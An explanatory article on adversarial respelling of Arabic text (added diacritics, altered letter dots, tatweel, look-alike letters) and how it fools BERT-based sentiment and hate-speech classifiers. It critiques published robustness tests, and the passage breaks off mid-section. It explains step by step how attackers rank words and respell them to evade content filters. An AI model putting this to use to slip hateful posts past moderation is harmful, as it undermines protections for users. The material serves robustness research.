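# Diacritic, letter-form and elongation perturbations against Arabic text classifiers

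## How Arabic is written and how a classifier reads it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment analysis, or hateful or not hateful in hate-speech detection. Arabic has unusually many ways to respell a word so that people still recognize it. A writer can add marks for the vowels, stretch the line that joins two letters, change or drop the dots on a letter, substitute a look-alike letter, or spell the word as it is pronounced in a dialect. Each change gives the classifier a different string of characters, which may change the label it assigns. If the label becomes wrong but a human reader would still label the text the same way, the altered text is an adversarial example.

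*Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (Rom and Bar, 2021) describes social-media users who type without letter dots, using special keyboards and apps, so that content filters will not flag their posts. Poets who mark the vowels of a line and typesetters who stretch a word to fill one also change how words are written, but not to evade a classifier. Judging how a classifier handles either kind of text requires some knowledge of the script and of how software processes characters.

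### Diacritics, letter dots and hamza

Almost 400 million people speak Arabic natively. They write it from right to left, with letters for the consonants and the long vowels. Small marks above or below the consonants show the short vowels, but most writers usually leave them out. The word for "book", *kitāb*, therefore appears as four letters, k-t-ā-b, and the reader supplies the *i*.

This leaves a lot for the reader to work out. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the two letters m-n, which can stand for *min* "from", *man* "who", *manna* "he granted" or *mannun* "a favor", among others. Educated readers manage because Arabic words are built on regular patterns, sentences tend to follow a usual order, and context resolves most of the remaining ambiguity.

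The optional marks are the diacritics, or *tashkil*. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number (its code point), has 52 of them for the Arabic script, but ordinary modern text needs only nine. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diacritics Matter?*, sort the nine into four types:

- three short vowels (*a*, *u*, *i*), together with the *sukun*, which shows that a consonant has no vowel after it
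- three endings that add an *n* sound to an indefinite noun or adjective (*-an*, *-un*, *-in*)
- the *shadda*, which doubles a consonant
- the *dagger alif*, a rare mark for a long *a*

Letter dots (*i'jam*) are just as small, but they distinguish the many Arabic consonants that share a basic shape. One dot below makes ب (*b*), two above make ت (*t*), and three above make ث (*th*). At the start or in the middle of a word, ن (*n*) and ي (*y*) also have this shape. Without dots, *biḥār* "seas" and *najjār* "carpenter" look identical. Dots came into the script after the rise of Islam, when people who did not speak Arabic natively began to read it. According to Rom and Bar, typed text now always has them, while people writing by hand sometimes forget a few.

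The term "diacritic" can mislead, because some papers on Arabic classifiers also use it for the dots on letters, and the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, calls those dots "diacritical marks". The standard encodes dots and diacritics differently. A diacritic is a separate character that follows its letter in the string, while a letter and its dots form a single character that the standard never splits into a shape plus dots. A program can therefore strip diacritics by deleting characters, but to remove dots it has to replace one letter with another.

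Hamza has features of both a letter and a diacritic. It is a consonant, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". Sometimes it stands alone as a letter (ء), and sometimes it sits on another letter, as in أ, where it looks very much like a diacritic. Omitting it is a spelling mistake, as Inoue and colleagues point out, unlike omitting a vowel mark. The letter أ has its own code point, U+0623, but software can also build it from a plain alef (ا) followed by a combining hamza, U+0654. The same letter can therefore be stored as strings of different lengths.

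### Joined letters and the tatweel

Arabic letters join up in print as well as in handwriting, and their shapes depend on their neighbors. A letter that joins on both sides has four shapes, one for standing alone and one each for the beginning, middle and end of a joined group. A few letters, such as alef, join only to the letter before them. These shapes are not normally part of a classifier's input, because Unicode gives each letter one code point whatever its position, and the font picks the shape at display time. Unicode also has separate code points, called "presentation forms", for many of the individual shapes. The Unicode Consortium advises against using them in general interchange, but anyone looking for characters that resemble ordinary letters can still use them.

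Because the letters join, a writer can lengthen the stroke between them. Printers traditionally stretch words this way to fill out a line, where an English printer would widen the spaces. On a computer, the character U+0640, called the tatweel or *kashida*, adds a stretch of connecting line and has no sound or meaning. In *kitāb* it fits between *k* and *t*, or between *t* and *ā*. It does not fit well between *ā* and *b* because alef does not join to the letter after it, so the tatweel would attach only to the *b* and leave a loose stroke that a reader would notice. A test that inserts tatweels at random positions will produce some of these odd-looking words.

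### Standard Arabic and the dialects

*ARBERT & MARBERT* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, 2021) describes Arabic as a collection of languages, varieties and dialects. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal variety used in news and official documents. People speak a regional dialect in daily conversation, and many also write it on social media. MSA has a standard spelling but most dialects do not, so two writers can spell the same dialect word differently without either being wrong.

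Spelling can vary even in MSA. *AraBERT* (Antoun, Baly and Hajj, 2020) mentions that the name Syria has two current spellings, سوريا and سورية, which differ in the last letter.

The texts researchers use to test classifiers usually mix MSA and dialect. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, ran an automatic dialect identifier over three well-known collections of Arabic posts with sentiment labels. It labeled 57% of sentences as MSA in ASTD, 61% in ArSAS and 78% in the SemEval-2017 set. These are a model's estimates, and the identifier could only choose between MSA and dialect, but they suggest that a good part of an "unperturbed" test set is in dialect, which has no fixed spelling.

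### One word as a string of characters

The word كتاب, "book", shows what the changes do. The table lists the characters in the order a computer stores them, so the first, *k*, is the rightmost on the screen.

| Version | Appearance | Code points | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | كتاب | U+0643 U+062A U+0627 U+0628 | – |
| With diacritics | كِتَاب | U+0643 U+0650 U+062A U+064E U+0627 U+0628 | two characters inserted |
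| With tatweel | كتـاب | U+0643 U+062A U+0640 U+0627 U+0628 | one character inserted |
| Dots changed on *t* | كباب | U+0643 U+0628 U+0627 U+0628 | one character replaced |
| Dots removed from *t* | كٮاب | U+0643 U+066E U+0627 U+0628 | one character replaced |

Diacritics and tatweel insert characters but leave the four original letters in order, so a program can recover the plain word exactly by deleting the insertions. Changing the dots replaces one letter with another. The string keeps its length but loses the *t*, so recovering the original word requires inferring it from context.

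Readers interpret the two dot changes differently. Replacing the two dots above with one below happens to produce *kabāb*, "kebab", an ordinary word, so a person may well read it that way, and a classifier that does the same has made no mistake. The dotless shape, U+066E, is not a letter of modern Arabic, so a reader knows that something is missing and guesses what it is. Rom and Bar's impression, which they did not test, is that most native speakers can still follow undotted text.

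Strings can also differ without looking different. When a consonant has both a shadda and a vowel mark, correct spelling puts the shadda first, but both orders look the same on screen. Elgamal and colleagues found the correct order in only 60% of such pairs in their newspaper text. Unicode defines normalization forms that put equivalent sequences like these in a single order. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, an opinion piece with case studies from several languages, Gorman and Pinter (2024) urge developers to apply one of these forms consistently and, in most cases, to keep the diacritics.

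### How common diacritics are in natural text

A tester who adds diacritics to a sentence needs to know whether the result resembles anything people write. The best counts of diacritics come from a collection by Elgamal and colleagues, which later papers call the Partially Diacritized Dataset. It covers five genres of human writing, plus text from ChatGPT.

| Genre | Words with at least one diacritic | Diacritics per marked word |
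|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% | 3.2 |
| Poetry | 53.8% | 2.1 |
| Novels | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| United Nations documents | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| News | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT output | 5.3% | 1.9 |

The news figure is probably a little high for Arabic news in general. It comes from two newspapers, *Asharq Al-Awsat* and *Al-Hayat*, and the researchers passed over two other sources, *Al-Ahram* and the Xinhua agency, because they had so few diacritics. The ChatGPT text is an odd case because the researchers who produced it had asked the model to correct unmarked Arabic, and it added diacritics without being asked, seemingly at random.

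News writers also use diacritics selectively. In the newspaper sample, 62.8% of the diacritics are the mark for the ending *-an*, which makes up under 1% of the diacritics in fully marked news text. Fully marked news text averages four diacritics per word, while a newspaper writer typically puts one mark on one word in eighty, to resolve an ambiguity. A test that marks every vowel in a sentence produces text like that in a children's book, which is legitimate Arabic but very different from most classifiers' input.

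The dataset contains no social media, the genre that matters most for sentiment and hate-speech work. Inoue and colleagues describe user-generated text as largely free of diacritics but give no count. They did count diacritics in three sets of Arabic test questions for language models. In two sets, 1.2% and 1.5% of words had diacritics, much like news. In the third, built from school exams, 19% did.

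### From characters to a label

The classifiers in the Arabic tests are mostly based on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. Developers first train such a network to fill in hidden words in a large amount of unlabeled text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of labeled examples. The trained classifier processes a post in four steps.

Before text reaches the model, a preprocessing script typically replaces web addresses and user names with placeholders. It may also delete diacritics or tatweels, or apply orthographic normalization, a fixed set of rules that maps several spellings of a word to one. Whatever the script removes cannot affect the model.

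A tokenizer then cuts the text into subword tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how WordPiece, the BERT tokenizer, splits text into words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on to the end. The vocabulary lists pieces that begin a word separately from pieces that occur inside one. If nothing matches at some point, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has found in that word and replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token.

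A toy vocabulary might contain the entries *ktāb*, *kt* and *k* for the beginning of a word, and *+t*, *+b*, *+ā* and *+āb* for the rest of it.

- Plain *ktāb* matches at once and becomes one token.
- With a tatweel after the *t*, the longest match is *kt*. Next comes the tatweel, which has no entry, so the whole word becomes unknown. Had the vocabulary included an inside piece for the tatweel, the result would have been three tokens: *kt*, the tatweel, *+āb*.
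- With its two vowel marks, the word again becomes unknown. If the vocabulary had entries for the marks, it would break into five tokens.
- With the dotless shape in place of *t*, the tokenizer matches *k*, fails on the next character and returns unknown. Three of the four letters were perfectly familiar, and the model sees none of them.
- *Kbāb* comes out as *k*, *+b*, *+āb*. Nothing is unknown, but these are the tokens of another word.

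The all-or-nothing rule explains why such a small change can have such a large effect. In *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022), a four-character word with one character outside the vocabulary likewise becomes a single unknown token.

Whether a character has an entry depends on the text from which the developers built the vocabulary, and the usual Arabic preprocessing creates the weakness by removing characters from that text. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues removed diacritics from their training text, and Inoue and colleagues removed both diacritics and tatweels before training their tokenizer. Characters deleted beforehand cannot enter the vocabulary. This does no harm if everyone who uses the model cleans the input in the same way, but a test that skips the cleaning measures the effect of skipping it as much as it measures the model. Dotless letters differ because they are rare in ordinary text and the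 usual cleaning leaves them unchanged. Rom and Bar saw their model's tokenizer turn words with such letters into unknown tokens.

Some versions of byte-pair encoding and SentencePiece, the main alternatives to WordPiece, represent a character by its bytes when they have no entry for it. This avoids unknown tokens but splits the word into many small pieces. Inoue and colleagues observed this in Jais, a family of Arabic language models whose tokenizers turn one diacritic into several bytes. Diacritics raised the number of pieces per word in all nine tokenizers they examined.

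In the third step, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 in standard-size BERT) that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used in text. Twelve layers then modify each vector based on the others. A common word that is a single token starts with a vector learned from a great many sentences. A word split into fragments starts with vectors for pieces such as *k* and *+t*, which occur in many unrelated words, and the layers must identify the word from their sequence. An unknown token is worse because it has the same vector whatever word it replaced, so a post in which every word contains a dotless letter reaches the model as one vector repeated. If only one word is unknown, the rest of the sentence may still indicate the label, depending largely on whether the unknown word was the one expressing the sentiment.

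*What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested search with three multilingual models that turn text into vectors and compare them. It measured how often each model placed the right verse of classical Arabic poetry among its first five results. With the diacritics in place, the rates were 2%, 9% and 18%. Removing diacritics and tatweels raised them to 49%, 37% and 52%. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between verses with diacritics and vocabularies without them. Search is a harsher test than classification because it needs a close match between two vectors, while a classifier only needs a vector to fall on the correct side of a boundary. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless the marked and unmarked versions of a verse have very different vectors.

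The last step produces the label. As Antoun and colleagues describe it, the tokenizer puts a special marker token in front of every text, and the classifier uses only that token's final vector, which by then has drawn on all the others. A simple layer converts it into one score *z* for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. A perturbation succeeds when it makes another label more probable than the correct one, so texts classified by a narrow margin are the easiest to attack.

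Splitting words into many fragments can also make a text too long for the classifier. Models accept a limited number of tokens, and Inoue and colleagues used a limit of 128 when fine-tuning their sentiment classifiers. If each word breaks into five or six pieces, the end of a long post could be cut off, though a short post would still fit.

### The models in the tests

Five models, or families of models, recur in the research on Arabic perturbations.

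- mBERT is Google's multilingual BERT, for more than 100 languages. Its Arabic comes from Wikipedia and is therefore MSA, and only about 5,000 of its 110,000 vocabulary entries are Arabic.
- AraBERT, from Antoun and colleagues, is a BERT for Arabic alone. Its first version learned from 24 gigabytes of mostly news text in MSA.
- MARBERT, from Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, learned from a billion Arabic tweets in MSA and dialects and has 100,000 vocabulary entries.
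- CAMeLBERT, from Inoue and colleagues, is a family with separate models for MSA, dialectal and classical Arabic. The Mix model combines all three, with 17.3 billion words of training text and a vocabulary of 30,000.
- XLM-T, from Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados (2021), in *XLM-T*, takes the multilingual model XLM-R and trains it further on 198 million tweets in over thirty languages. Its makers also fine-tuned it for sentiment in eight languages, Arabic included.

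AraBERT versions differ in whether they split words before tokenizing them. Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so *kitāb* "book" and *al-kitāb* "the book" would each need a vocabulary entry. Versions 1 and 2 avoid this duplication by first running a program called Farasa, which separates such prefixes and suffixes from the word. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 skip this step, as *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026) explains. In versions 1 and 2, a respelled word can cause errors in Farasa as well as in the tokenizer. A robustness result for AraBERT therefore needs a version number to show whether the tested model used Farasa.

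## Setting up a robustness test

A robustness test measures how many of a classifier's correct labels change when testers respell the texts. The result depends on the attacker they assume, the respellings they allow, the words the attacker picks, and how they measure the damage. Published tests of Arabic classifiers differ on all of these points, so their figures are seldom directly comparable.

### The attacker

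An attacker may want to get a hateful post past a filter, or to make the filter flag a harmless one. *Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?*, a conference paper on Arabic bot detection, reports that evasion through altered letter dots is common in conflict-affected regions. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack targeted if it aims at one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The two are the same when there are only two labels, but with seven news topics an untargeted attack can succeed with any of six wrong labels.

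The tester also has to decide what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the output. Alshemali and Kalita chose the black-box setting in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* because most companies offer their classifiers as online services. Their attack still relies on the model's confidence in each label, but someone posting on a social network sees at most whether the post stays up.

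Such a person could instead prepare the attack on their own model and hope that it also works on the target. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, tried this with book reviews. They built a classifier on an English BERT and produced 696 respelled reviews that fooled it. Of these, 219 (31%) also fooled an AraBERT classifier. The true rate may be lower, because they do not report how many of the 696 reviews AraBERT had already mislabeled in the original spelling.

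The number of substitutions tried also affects the result. Alshemali and Kalita try every look-alike letter in a word and keep the substitution that hurts the model most, which comes close to the worst that one wrong letter can do. A random substitution better shows the effect of an ordinary typo.

### Which changes are valid

A change is valid if a native reader can recover the intended word and would give the text the same label as before. For classification, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) requires only the same label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four limits a tester can set: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, stays close to the original in its characters, and does not look tampered with. Not every test needs all four. In that paper's example, readers of an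 illegally shared PDF know that someone has altered it and do not care. Readers of undotted posts probably also know and do not care, whereas a fake product review fails if customers find it odd.

Dot changes can be hard to judge. Without its three dots, شعب (*shaʿb*, "people") becomes سعب, which is not a word in current use, so a reader sees a mistake and restores the dots. The same change turns شعر (*shiʿr*, "poetry") into سعر (*siʿr*, "price"), so أعجبني شعر الكتاب, "I liked the book's poetry", becomes "I liked the book's price". The new sentence is still positive, so it meets Dyrmishi and colleagues' criterion, but nothing in it would lead a reader to recover "poetry". A sentiment classifier that switches its label to negative is wrong for both sentences, but a topic classifier that switches from literature to shopping may well be right.

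Alshemali and Kalita tried to avoid such cases by checking each respelling against two Arabic word collections and discarding real words. The check missed one of their printed examples, which changes كتاب ممتع, "an enjoyable book", to كتاب مميع. They treat مميع as a non-word, but it can be read as *mumayyaʿ*, "diluted", and the same letters appear in a common term for blood thinners. The new phrase, "a watered-down book", is not praise, but the rest of the review is favourable enough that most people would still call it positive.

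Diacritics can also change a word's meaning. If a writer used علم for *ʿilm* "knowledge", marking it as *ʿalam* "flag" is not a valid change, even though neither word expresses sentiment. Vowels at the ends of words can change the label too. The phrase ما أجمل السماء means "How beautiful the sky is!" when read as *mā ajmala s-samāʾa*, but "What is the most beautiful thing in the sky?" when read as *mā ajmalu s-samāʾi*. A program that inserts vowel marks at random could turn the compliment into the question, and the correct label would then be "neutral".

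In some tasks the spelling itself is evidence for the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Arabic dialect identification has the same problem. In *Aladdin Genies*, Alshahrani and Alshahrani replaced the word ending ة with ه, a common informal spelling. This changed 43% to 65% of the labels from three dialect classifiers but only about 6% from three sentiment classifiers. Some of the new dialect labels may have been reasonable.

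Readers have to judge these cases, and the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how similar two texts are, because sentences with different meanings can look alike. They instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether a change preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Two well-known English attacks that swap in synonyms scored 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened the limits on one of them to match readers' judgments, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

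Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people label English reviews, some of them altered by word-replacement attacks. No participant saw two versions of the same text. The participants gave the expected label to 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones. The unaltered reviews are an essential control, because a result of 85% for respelled texts would mean very little damage if the result for untouched texts was only 89%.

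Most Arabic studies have not checked how people would label the altered text. Alshemali and Kalita believe that most readers can understand their examples but did not test this. Laatyaoui and Saber gave 100 altered reviews to 20 native speakers, with 15 seconds per review, but measured only whether they noticed the changes, not how they would label the reviews.

### Choosing which words to change

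An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can look for the words that matter most before changing anything. Let F(text) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Gao and colleagues' replace-one score measures how far this falls when an unknown token takes the place of word *i*:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ)

Their combined score uses shortened texts instead. The head score is the change in F when the word joins the words before it, and the tail score is the change when it joins the words after it:

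Head(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Tail(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

Combined(xᵢ) = Head(xᵢ) + λ · Tail(xᵢ)

The tester chooses λ, the weight of the tail score. Laatyaoui and Saber set it to 1.

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence الكتاب ليس مملا بل ممتع ("The book is not boring but enjoyable") a 0.90 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and λ is 1.

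| Word | F if unknown | Replace-one | F up to this word | Head | F from this word on | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *al-kitāb* "the book" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| *laysa* "is not" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| *mumillan* "boring" | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| *bal* "but rather" | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
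| *mumtiʿ* "enjoyable" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

For *mumtiʿ*, the replace-one score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Its head score is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22 and its tail score is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, for a combined score of 0.60. Both methods rank *mumtiʿ* first and *laysa* second. The probability drops to 0.40 when *mumtiʿ* is unknown, so any respelling that the tokenizer turns into an unknown token would make the classifier label this sentence negative. Replace-one scoring takes six queries here, and combined scoring takes ten.

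SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words to the text in every possible order and averages the change in F that each word brings:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of words that leaves out word *i*. Five words have 32 subsets and 33 words have more than eight billion, so the software approximates the average. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, describe a setting that masks one token at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place, which sounds much closer to replace-one scoring than to the full average. They also rank tokens by the size of the score. If they ignored the sign, a word such as *mumillan*, which counts against the correct label, could rank first in some sentences,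 and damaging it would only raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

Choosing words by rank lowers accuracy more than choosing them at random, but perhaps by less than one would expect. When Laatyaoui and Saber made one small change per review, accuracy fell by 2.24 percentage points with ranked words and by 1.20 with random ones. Without a random comparison, a tester cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the respelling and how much from the choice of word.

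### Accuracy drop and attack success rate

The accuracy drop is the accuracy before the change minus the accuracy after it, in percentage points. The attack success rate leaves out texts that the model got wrong from the start:

attack success rate = (texts right before and wrong after) / (texts right before)

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. After respelling, it gets 180 of those 900 wrong, and by luck it gets 30 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy is now 75%, a drop of 15 points, while the attack success rate is 180/900, or 20%. Some papers divide the drop by the starting accuracy, which here gives 15/90, or 17%. Gao and colleagues do this, so their average decrease of 68% for one type of model does not mean accuracy fell by 68 points.

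Laatyaoui and Saber attacked only texts that the model had labeled correctly, so an attack couldn't raise accuracy by accidentally correcting a wrong label. The attack's success rate is therefore the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Their one-word attack lowered accuracy from 74.08% to 71.84%, so its success rate was 2.24/74.08, or about 3%.

Sample sizes vary a good deal. Alshemali and Kalita drew 1,280 texts at random. Alshahrani and Alshahrani used 250 texts from each dataset, so a success rate of 10% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. Alshemali and Kalita also used McNemar's test to check that the drop was not due to chance. The test uses only texts whose result changed. If *b* texts went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic for the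 invented example is 107.

### Edit distance and embedding similarity

Edit distance, in its usual Levenshtein form, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Papers often convert it to a percentage, sometimes without naming the denominator. Adding three diacritics to the four letters of كتاب gives كِتَابُ, an edit distance of 3. The rate is 75% when divided by the original four characters, but 43% when divided by the seven characters of the new string. Changing the dots on one letter gives 25% either way, because the length stays the same.

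Alajmi and colleagues report a "perturbation rate" based on Levenshtein distance but do not define the denominator. They attribute the higher rates of their look-alike attack to each replaced letter counting as a deletion plus an insertion, but their printed formula counts a replacement as one edit.

Embedding similarity is supposed to measure whether the meaning has survived. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, A·B / (|A| |B|). Alajmi and colleagues also use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), with a score based on the angle itself:

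similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π

On the angular scale, 50% means that the vectors are at right angles and have no similarity. For the diacritic attack on mBERT, the paper reports a cosine similarity of 90% and an angular similarity of 68%. These scores cannot come from the same vectors, because a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to 86% on the angular scale.

Neither score is reliable for respelled text, because the encoder has its own tokenizer, which the new spelling can also disrupt. Diacritics may cause it to split a familiar word into fragments, which changes the vector and lowers the score even though a reader sees the same sentence. The score can also be too high. If two different words both contain a dotless letter that is missing from the encoder's vocabulary, both may become the unknown token, and two sentences with different meanings would then get a perfect score.

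The first error seems to have affected Alajmi and colleagues' diacritic test. The average number of inserted marks differed between target models, and cosine similarity fell as the perturbation rate rose.

| Target model | Perturbation rate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 10% | 90% |
| AraBERT | 15% | 84% |
| MARBERT | 28.5% | 57% |
| XLM-T | 33% | 53% |

The attack added marks without changing any letters, so the cosine similarity score mostly reflects how many marks it added. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider cosine similarity a poor substitute for human judgment even for English word replacements, where the encoder at least recognizes the words.

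### The design of Alajmi and colleagues' test

Alajmi and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in July 2026. They fine-tuned AraBERT, MARBERT, CAMeLBERT, mBERT and XLM-T to label tweets as positive or negative. Their data came from two existing collections, ArSAS and the Arabic part of the XLM-T set, and mixed MSA with dialect. They used 14,700 of the roughly 16,000 tweets for training and 1,080 for testing. They deleted numbers, punctuation, emojis and non-Arabic characters, and balanced the two classes by up-sampling and down-sampling. The tweets contained no diacritics to begin with.

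They ran six untargeted black-box attacks:

- inserting diacritics
- replacing letters with look-alikes, such as letters that differ by a dot
- replacing letters to imitate the spelling of another dialect
- replacing important words with synonyms that AraBERT proposes
- replacing conjunctions with similar ones
- paraphrasing the whole text with AraT5, a model for generating Arabic text

The first three attacks don't use word importance, while the two word-replacement attacks measure it with SHAP. Every model received the same paraphrases, but the other attacks produced different texts for each model. The synonym attack takes its new words from AraBERT's vocabulary, which may favor AraBERT when it is also the target. No human readers checked the altered texts.

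MARBERT labeled 99% of the unaltered test tweets correctly, or all but about 11 of them. AraBERT, CAMeLBERT and XLM-T reached 94% or 95%, and mBERT 87%. MARBERT's score is surprisingly high for sentiment, given that Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants agreed with the dataset on only 89% of unaltered English reviews. One possible reason is that some tweets were in both the training and test sets. Up-sampling usually means copying texts from the smaller class, which could put the same tweet in both sets if it was done before the split. The paper does not say which came first. Retweets could have the same effect.

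Duplicates would have helped all five models, so they do not fully explain MARBERT's lead. MARBERT may also be better at this kind of text because it was trained on tweets. The robustness figures could be too high as well, since a model may still give a memorized tweet the same label after a respelling that would cause an error on a new tweet. Anyone can count the duplicates because the dataset is public.

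Alajmi and colleagues also write that they altered a subset of the data, but do not give its size. All ten accuracies they report for the diacritic and look-alike attacks after adversarial training match multiples of 1/115 rounded to two decimals. For example, 22.61% is 26 of 115, and 95.65% is 110 of 115. These two attacks therefore probably used 115 texts, not 1,080. With 115 texts, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

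### Whether the usual preprocessing was in place

AraBERT's model card, aubmindlab's *AraBERT v1 & v2*, recommends applying the developers' cleaning function before training or testing on any dataset. The function deletes diacritics and tatweels by default, according to the package description on PyPI. Running it on text with added diacritics would restore the original text exactly, so AraBERT's accuracy would not change. In Alajmi and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 94% to 2%, so they cannot have applied the function with its default settings to the altered tweets. The 2% is therefore AraBERT's accuracy without its recommended preprocessing.

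MARBERT's tokenizer, by contrast, removes some perturbations without the tester's knowledge. Keleg's copy of its settings, *Sentence-ALDi / tokenizer_config.json*, has lowercasing switched on and accent stripping left unset. According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documentation, an unset accent option follows the lowercasing setting. The tokenizer therefore deletes combining marks, including Arabic diacritics. It also reduces أ to a plain alef, because it separates the hamza from the letter before deleting the marks.

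Alshahrani and Alshahrani found that removing diacritics or simplifying the forms of alef changed no labels in their two MARBERT classifiers, one for sentiment and one for dialect. The same edits changed the labels of 5.6% to 10.8% of texts with two CAMeLBERT sentiment classifiers. Inoue and colleagues did not set CAMeLBERT's tokenizer to strip accents, so diacritics reach the model unless the tester removes them first. The cased version of mBERT also keeps accents, as a user showed with the word "résumé" in the forum thread *Why multilingual BERT tokenizer doesn't remove accent markers?*.

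This probably explains most of MARBERT's resistance to diacritics in Alajmi and colleagues' test, where it still reached 94%. If the tokenizer removed every mark, though, MARBERT should have stayed at 99%. The small sample may account for the difference, or the marks may have changed how Farasa split the words before they reached the tokenizer.

Alajmi and colleagues say they ran Farasa on the whole dataset, a step that suits only AraBERT versions 1 and 2, but they do not say which AraBERT version they used. They also say they tokenized with SentencePiece, although MARBERT, CAMeLBERT, mBERT and AraBERT version 2 have WordPiece vocabularies. The high accuracies on clean text still suggest that each model received tokens it knew. A tester can avoid such doubts by naming the exact model version, printing the tokens for a few altered texts, and running each attack both with and without the developers'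 preprocessing.

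## Adding and removing vowel diacritics

A tester can change the diacritics in an Arabic text without changing its letters, by removing the existing diacritics, adding a few, adding the complete correct set, or adding arbitrary ones. Published results range from no loss of performance to the near-total failure of a classifier, partly because researchers have tested different changes.

### Effects on the reader and the tokenizer

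*Do Diacritics Matter?*, by Inoue and colleagues, uses the word كاتب (*kātib*, "writer") to illustrate the difference between lexemic diacritics, which distinguish one word from another, and inflectional diacritics, which distinguish the grammatical forms of a single word.

| Diacritics | Spelling | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | كاتب | "writer" or "he corresponded", depending on context |
| One, correct | كاتِب | *kātib*, "writer" |
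| All, correct | كَاتِبٌ | *kātibun*, "a writer" as the subject of a sentence |
| One, wrong word | كاتَب | *kātab*, "he corresponded" |
| One, wrong ending | كاتبٍ | *kātibin*, "a writer" after a preposition |

A single correct diacritic helps the reader, and the full set makes the text look like a schoolbook. A wrong lexemic diacritic produces a different word. *ALHD* (2025), a dataset for detecting machine-written Arabic, gives the example of جمل, which is *jamal* "camel" with one set of vowels and *jumal* with another (the paper translates it as "paragraphs", though "sentences" is more usual). In a story about a desert journey, most people would probably read "camel" even if the diacritics marked *jumal*, but in a short post they might not. A wrong diacritic on a grammatical ending is only a grammatical mistake, and many readers may not notice it because the spoken dialects have dropped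 most of these endings.

If the tokenizer's vocabulary has no diacritics and it follows WordPiece's all-or-nothing rule, however, one diacritic turns the whole word into an unknown token. Adding more diacritics to that word makes no further difference, whether or not they are correct, so the last four rows of the table are all the same input to such a model. The damage depends on how many words have a diacritic, so putting one on every word does as much harm as adding the full set.

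The effect is more gradual with a tokenizer that falls back on bytes. Each diacritic adds one or more pieces, so a fully marked word splits into more pieces than a lightly marked one, and the model can in principle tell correct diacritics from wrong ones.

Removing diacritics gives a word its everyday spelling, and usually its everyday tokens. In news, where about one word in eighty has a diacritic, removal leaves most sentences unchanged. In classical poetry it changes the text a lot, and *What the Query Remembers* found that search improved greatly afterward. But both the reader and the model lose any hints the writer gave by adding the diacritics.

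### Five sentiment classifiers

Alajmi and colleagues added diacritics to tweets that had none. They describe the attack as inserting "a variety of Arabic diacritics" and do not say whether these had to be correct. In their example, a six-word proverb, five of the words receive at least one diacritic.

The attack success rates below follow from the two accuracies, on the assumption that the attack never corrected a wrong label.

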